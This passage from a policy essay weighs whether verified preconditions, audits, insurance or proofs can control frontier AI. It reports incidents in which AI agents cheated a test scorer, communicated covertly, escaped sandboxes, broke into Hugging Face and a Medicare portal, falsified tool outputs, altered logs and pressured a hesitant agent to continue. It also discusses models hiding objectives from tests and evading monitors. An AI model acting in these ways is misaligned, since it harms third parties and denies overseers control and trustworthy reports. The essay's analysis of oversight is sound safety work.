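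Fees are only one source of pressure on evaluators. An evaluator's staff may own shares in the developer, especially if they used to work there, or may hope for a job there. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften a report to keep its access. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, with no uniform rules for evaluators to rely on.

The usual safeguards from finance include disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditor and client, and a ban on selling the client other services. Brundage and colleagues add that payment must not depend on the result, but recognise that an auditor may still worry about future work. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. There are too few frontier AI companies to keep every client below that share. An auditor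 that worked only for the Accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each.

### Licensed verifiers, insurance and public money

Three proposals try to change who the auditor answers to.

In one approach, the government sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify developers. The government could withdraw a bad verifier's licence. The non-profit Fathom is the main advocate of this approach. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government cannot keep up with the technology and that companies should not assess their own models, so expert private bodies should test the models with their own methods. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs.

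Developers would usually still choose and pay their verifier. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verifiers competing for this business would gain by being lenient. Licensing verifiers gives some protection, but the licensing agency has to notice when one is lax, and the case for independent verification organisations assumes that agencies lack the expertise. Verifiers have an even stronger incentive to be lenient when a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits, as California's SB 813 proposed.

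The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. To use invented numbers, if a policy paid up to $1 billion and the developer had a 1 per cent chance of causing that much damage in a year, the insurer's expected cost would be $10 million. If a $1 million audit led to changes that halved the chance, it would cut that expected cost by $5 million, so the insurer would have good reason to demand a thorough audit. Germany's first boiler-inspection association, the forerunner of today's TÜV inspection bodies, was founded after an explosion at a brewery in 1865, and it both inspected and insured boilers.

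Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the odds, but frontier AI risks are new and poorly understood, and some insurers already exclude harm from AI. Because of the policy limit, the insurer in the example pays $1 billion whether the damage is $1 billion or $50 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to care about the difference, although the worst outcomes concern governments most. Insurance also covers only harms for which somebody can successfully claim. It seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as agents paying the wrong account, than to a catastrophe.

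With public funding, an auditor's income would no longer depend on the developer being audited. A government could do the checking itself, or developers could pay into a common fund and somebody else could appoint the auditors. Fathom reports that Anthropic has proposed pooled funding for evaluators. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since AAL-3 audits of all six signatories would cost $30 million a year at an assumed $5 million each.

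Finding the specialists would be harder. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough of them, and they worry about giving one institution so much power over AI. A government that wants its national developers to win a race may also be unwilling to hear bad news, and the secrecy around Executive Order 14409 shows that a government can run a check without informing the public. A common fund with independently appointed auditors and a duty to publish would avoid most of these problems, but a law would have to make developers contribute and grant access.

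### After a bad finding

An audit that finds a serious problem can prevent a model's release only if somebody has the power to stop it. Under the Accord, the finding goes to a board committee that should make sure the company fixes the problem, but the committee doesn't have to delay a launch in the meantime. The directors would have to weigh the finding against the income from the new model.

The other proposals differ most on this. Under the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would report an imminent threat to the federal and participating state attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. According to Fathom, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a release that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government an advisory role. Fathom would require verification for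 catastrophic dangers and keep it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

A law also has to specify what happens if the review period ends before the check is finished. The gates for agents' payments block the action when evidence is missing. De Mooy recommends the opposite default for government review, with the developer free to release the model when the period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. This prevents a government from holding up a model indefinitely for political reasons, but it also lets a developer release a model that a slow or understaffed reviewer hasn't finished checking.

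## Whether verified facts can be the main control

A gate on payments can protect a company from some frauds, and a check before release can protect the public from some dangerous models. It is a much stronger claim that such checks could be the main control on frontier AI, with everything else in a supporting role. A full case for that claim needs five premises:

1. Dangerous conduct consists of actions, and people can list in advance what must be true before each one is safe.
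2. Someone other than the AI system or its developer can check those preconditions.
3. Every dangerous action passes through the gate.
4. Checking can keep pace with what the systems do.
5. Neither understanding a model nor testing it is enough, alone, to justify letting it act.

The first four would show that gates can stop dangerous conduct. The last would show that the obvious alternatives cannot do the job instead.

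### Harmless steps and persuasion

People can list the preconditions of many dangerous acts, as hospitals do for prescriptions and banks do for large transfers. Salfeld-Nebgen lets each organisation decide which actions are risky enough to govern, and the hub governs only those. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that steps that are harmless on their own can still add up to harm. A gate can prevent this when the harm builds up in a quantity somebody has thought to count. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, for example, a limit on the total stopped the split payments.

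Other harm doesn't build up this way. On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but the note did no damage by itself. By July, hundreds of agents were using such messages to plan a break-in at another company.

Salfeld-Nebgen points out that human institutions have the same weakness. A doctor can write a prescription for an illegitimate purpose that meets every formal requirement. The comparison is fair, but a dishonest doctor usually works alone and sees a limited number of patients, while agents can divide a plan among hundreds of copies of themselves so that no single request looks strange.

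Persuasion is a harder case because it needs no tool. Konrad and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model had begun to flatter its users. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. Neither case involved an action that a gate would detect.

Text alone can also change what other agents do. During the July break-in, one agent stopped because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on.

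A gate can still prevent some of the harm from persuasion if it covers the action that the persuasion is meant to bring about. If an agent talks the finance manager into approving the altered invoice, the gate can still check with the bank who owns the account. This works for payments and software releases, but not for a vote, a resignation or a password that somebody reads out over the phone. A company could treat every message as an action with preconditions, but no outside register records whether a message manipulates its reader, because that depends on the reader.

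### Future effects and intentions

Gates that depend on verified facts work best when those facts can already be checked, such as whether a licence is valid or a test has passed. But the danger often comes from an action's later effects, and no institution can certify in advance that a software update will not bring down a hospital's computers a week later.

Engineers usually test a prediction by turning it into something they can observe. They might release a software update to 1 per cent of users, wait a day and check how many computers have crashed. This works when the harm appears early and the company can reverse it, but it works badly for a model that behaves well until it is widely used.

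Intentions are even harder to verify. The payee's bank can confirm who owns an account, but not why the agent wants to pay into it. A gate can work without verifying the intention if the action is safe whatever the reason for it. But some steps are harmless on their own and can still be part of a harmful plan, so whether to allow them depends on the agent's reason for taking them.

### Proofs and the physical world

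Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has worked with the physicist Max Tegmark on provably safe AI, would replace many of these predictions with proofs. He thinks infrastructure should reject any request from an AI system that doesn't come with a proof that the request obeys the rules. Critics often object that no method can verify all software. Omohundro replies that a general method is unnecessary because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and he expects AI to make the proofs quick and easy to produce.

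The harder dispute is about how far proofs reach into the physical world. Omohundro argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everything at everyday energies, and that each branch of engineering has formal models to build on. It is also possible to prove things about a system without simulating it. A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

where *x* is its distance from rest. It follows that the total energy, *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², never changes. Since ½*mv*² cannot be negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and so

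|*x*| ≤ √(2*E*/*k*)

With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its rest position.

The proof assumes that the spring doesn't weaken and that nobody pushes the weight. Somebody has to check both assumptions by looking. Critics argue more broadly that engineers model fluids, metals and semiconductors with separate approximations for each purpose, which they correct by experiment, rather than deriving the models from fundamental physics. A person who knew only the fundamental laws could not work out in practice how water freezes under high pressure. A formal model of a machine is therefore partly an empirical claim and may be wrong.

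Critics also object that a proof about one system does little to rule out harm elsewhere. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that the program's ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, somebody would first have to list every way that things outside the program can fail. The list for biology would be longer and far less certain.

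The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Omohundro accepts that the behaviour of an intelligent system is hard to predict in detail, and says that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attack by AI. He also regards AI systems that hide outside the protected infrastructure as a potentially huge problem. At least one of his critics considers the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure a useful supplement to work on AI systems' goals. Proofs that are easy to produce could make software and hardware much harder to break into, which would be valuable, but a gate could not use them to determine whether an action will cause harm somewhere that nobody has modelled.

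### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in isolated virtual computers (sandboxes), with fewer safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages through a shared internal service and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

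*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had got by cheating.

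They gained nothing from it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat. The test's difficulty was part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198.

An earlier break-in was smaller but took longer to come to light. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the portal's refusal to give it certain information. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

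To prevent these events, a gate would have had to cover a great deal:

| Event | What the gate would have had to cover | Fact it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents left each other messages | Every shared service that the agents could write to | OpenAI allows these agents to communicate |
| Agents reached the internet | Every route out of the sandbox, direct or indirect | This task requires this connection |
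| Agents used other people's credentials | Every use of a credential | Its owner gave it to this agent |
| Agents gained administrator powers at OpenAI | Every change of permissions on internal systems | A named employee approved the change |
| An agent got round the Medicare portal's refusal | Every request to an outside website | The site's owner permits this request |
| OpenAI resumed the tests in July after an earlier security incident | The decision to run the tests | The sandbox keeps the agents isolated |

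OpenAI did not have a gate of this kind, so the break-ins don't show that one would have failed. But a gate on only a short list of high-risk actions, such as payments and prescriptions, would not have been enough, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal had been looking things up on websites, which few companies would put on such a list.

Verification cannot replace containment, because a gate only works while every action has to pass through it. If OpenAI had made a gate the agents' only way out, like the Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, it would still have needed the sandbox to close every other way out. The sandbox was already meant to do that. OpenAI had tested it, and the agents got past it by combining flaws that nobody had known about. A gate that checked the sandbox's security before the tests began would probably have certified it as secure, which would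 have been a false acceptance.

The agents also tried to tamper with evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although all of these were crude tests that were easy to notice. Agents altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not find that they had changed the records used to produce the transcripts. This supports one part of the case for independent checks, which is that evidence is much more reliable when the party under scrutiny cannot alter it.

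### Warnings and alarms

OpenAI had warnings before July. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. A gate would have had an advantage here because it blocks by default, so nobody has to decide to intervene. OpenAI has since moved towards the same default for the most severe alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

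Other safeguards might have stopped the attack too. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not use them in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

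Both results come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 agents that joined the attack, would still leave seven, and a single agent had been enough to set up the July message board.

The Medicare case shows how much outsiders depended on the developer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and reported it by email on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the agency that runs Medicare took almost 36 hours to notice the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

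OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but the monitoring did not prevent the hack.

### The cost of checking

Software can check a fact in a fraction of a second. Checking falls behind when a person has to do it.

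*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of an AI system's work people would still have to review in a regulated financial firm. The study covered six kinds of document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund, screening names against a list and reconciling accounts. Ahuja tested each kind on four models in three set-ups, which gave 72 combinations, and repeated every run three times.

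Each combination faced two standards. To pass the demonstration standard, it had to get one case entirely right once. The production standard required four things:

- at least 99 per cent accuracy across all cases and runs;
- the same answer each time;
- at least 95 per cent of cited passages present in the source;
- stated confidence that was usefully higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

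Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration standard but only 32 passed the production standard. A company that buys a system after one successful demonstration has therefore learnt little about whether the system is reliable.

Ahuja then estimated how much output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1 per cent. The reviewer starts with the answers in which the system has least confidence and stops at a threshold. Ahuja set the threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

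| Set-up | Accuracy | Share a person must review | Combinations that stayed within the error limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checks its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain system gave no confidence levels, so the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. Asking for sources and confidence levels halved the reviewer's work but did not make the answers more accurate. Self-checking added little. Ahuja calls the self-checking set-up the only one that exceeded the error limit, but the set-up without self-checking also exceeded it in three of 20 cases. Even with perfect hindsight, a reviewer would have needed to inspect 47 per cent of the self-checked output, which suggests that reviewers who inspected 44 per cent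 sometimes stopped too soon.

The study is small, and Ahuja based the standards on one practitioner's view of what a firm needs. Four of the six kinds of work used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, at 100 per cent for extracting terms but about 80 per cent for reconciling accounts.

An answer key in the study was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third that had made the same error as the key looked perfect. The automated checks all passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only by looking into a result that seemed implausible.

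If people must review a fixed share of what agents do, review time grows as the agents do more. Suppose a company has to review 49 per cent of its invoices, and each review takes four minutes. With 100 invoices a day, the reviews take 196 minutes. With 1,000, they take almost 33 hours, a full day's work for about four people. To keep up, the company can hire reviewers, find more facts that software can confirm, or let more errors through.

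Reconstructing what agents did costs far more than checking a few facts beforehand. According to a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar incidents. At $300 each, analysing even 100 million would cost $30 billion, so a developer can examine only a small fraction in that much detail.

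Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search around 50 petabytes of records. Such reviews depend on AI, which may share the errors of the models it checks. METR and Redwood relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of their analysis agents failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

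These costs are a reason to use gates wherever people know in advance which facts matter. They also show that when people don't know, investigators have to search through everything.

### Understanding the model

The remaining premise concerns the alternatives to a gate, one of which is to approve a model only when researchers understand how it works internally. Konrad and colleagues accept what they call the open-box principle, that evidence about a model's inner workings is relevant to decisions about its use. The open-box fallacy is to demand that this evidence also settle those decisions.

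They reject that demand for two reasons. People don't need to understand a system's mechanism where someone can check its outputs independently. And a complete explanation of the mechanism would not show that anyone monitors the system, answers for its mistakes or hears appeals. They also cite Jonas and Kording to argue that full access to a system's parts does not guarantee an understanding of what it does.

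The argument is convincing for a model that assesses loans, because a bank can compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later repay. It is weaker when a question cannot be answered from the model's outputs, such as when a regulator wants to know whether a model has hidden goals.

### Testing the model

The other alternative is to test the model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test results as a model without one.

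Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden objective is 10 per cent, and that a model without one always passes the test. If the test would expose half of the models that have one, a pass lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053

or about 5 per cent. If a model with a hidden objective can always recognise the test and behave well, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The test has then provided no information. Tests therefore have some value as long as models sometimes slip, but they lose it as models get better at telling tests from real use.

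Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a certain skill, or for measuring bias and robustness. They object to laws that treat the same tests as evidence about deception and hidden goals. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, and concentrated on seven. None of the seven consistently matched the evidence it called for to the access that outside evaluators have.

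They would add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1 in 100 flagged responses would be deceptive. A flag is therefore enough reason to investigate a response, but not to conclude that the model was deceptive.

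Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it may replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A developer could train a model to pass a probe of its internals without changing what the model does. They therefore want three kinds of internal evidence to agree, and they propose a voluntary trial before any legal requirement. They would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely detected hidden objectives from behaviour alone.

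So it is still true, at least for the most serious risks, that neither understanding nor testing is a sufficient basis for the decision on its own. But this is not a particular reason to prefer gates, because a gate that depends on containment is not sufficient on its own either.

### Is an AI system like a licensed professional?

Salfeld-Nebgen's main argument for gates is historical. Societies have governed doctors, judges and financial officers by demanding evidence when they act, without trying to control how they reason. If this works for people, whose minds nobody can inspect, it might work for AI.

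The historical account is only partly right. It fits prescribing, but judges in many countries have to publish their reasons, and appeal courts overturn judgments when those reasons are bad. Societies also rely on more than evidence at the moment of action. Surgeons go through examinations and supervised practice, and Konrad and colleagues also point to liability, discipline and the power to withdraw a licence. On this record, checking the facts behind an act is one safeguard among many.

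Konrad and colleagues call their use of the analogy "institutional, not anthropomorphic". They claim that societies can grant authority without full understanding, not that AI resembles a person. This is a reasonable defence, but the institutions work partly because people have things to lose, such as a surgeon's income, reputation and freedom. A model has none of these, so penalties can influence only the company behind it.

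Medical boards also assume that bad doctors are fairly rare and act separately. In July, most of the activity came from many copies of one model working together. The agents found a general method of cheating on the test within about four hours, while a disciplinary case against a doctor can take months.

AI is in some respects easier to govern than doctors are. A developer can record every step a model takes, repeat the same situation thousands of times and withdraw every copy it controls at once. OpenAI quarantined the research model after the break-in, which no medical board can do to a type of doctor. Developers can also read much of a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's later analysis found clear warnings there.

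The analogy therefore supports demanding evidence before consequential acts and keeping the power to withdraw permission, but not ignoring how an AI system reasons. Societies do not need to examine a surgeon's thoughts because they have other grounds for trusting surgeons, and many of those grounds are missing for AI.

### Main control or one layer

The claim that verified facts should be the main control, so that an action goes ahead once its preconditions have been confirmed, is easy to confuse with the claim that verification should be one layer beside alignment (training a system to have acceptable aims), containment and monitoring. The difference matters when the layers give conflicting results. Suppose the bank and the supplier both confirm the new account, but a monitor reports that the company's agent has been exchanging hidden messages with other agents. The payment goes through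 if verified facts are the main control, but stops if verification is one layer among several.

Omohundro comes closest to the first conclusion, since he would have infrastructure refuse every request that lacks a proof. Salfeld-Nebgen defends a narrower version, limited to actions an organisation has designated high-risk, and recommends combining it with monitoring and human review. That version is persuasive for payments, prescriptions and software releases if the facts are on record elsewhere and the agent has no other way to act. Konrad and colleagues also want verification to decide whether an organisation may use a system. But they include monitoring, appeals and evidence about the model's inner workings, so their position is closer to the second conclusion than their vocabulary suggests.

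In response to the break-in, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a layered plan with four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Independent verification is not one of them. Seth and Sankarapu also favour a layered approach. In their view, restrictions on what a model can do limit the risk only while the restrictions hold, and evidence about the model itself addresses a separate question.

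Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control the most advanced AI systems, and that restricting what these systems can do is at best a temporary measure. More layers of safeguards could make them safer, but he does not think that is enough when the risk is human extinction.
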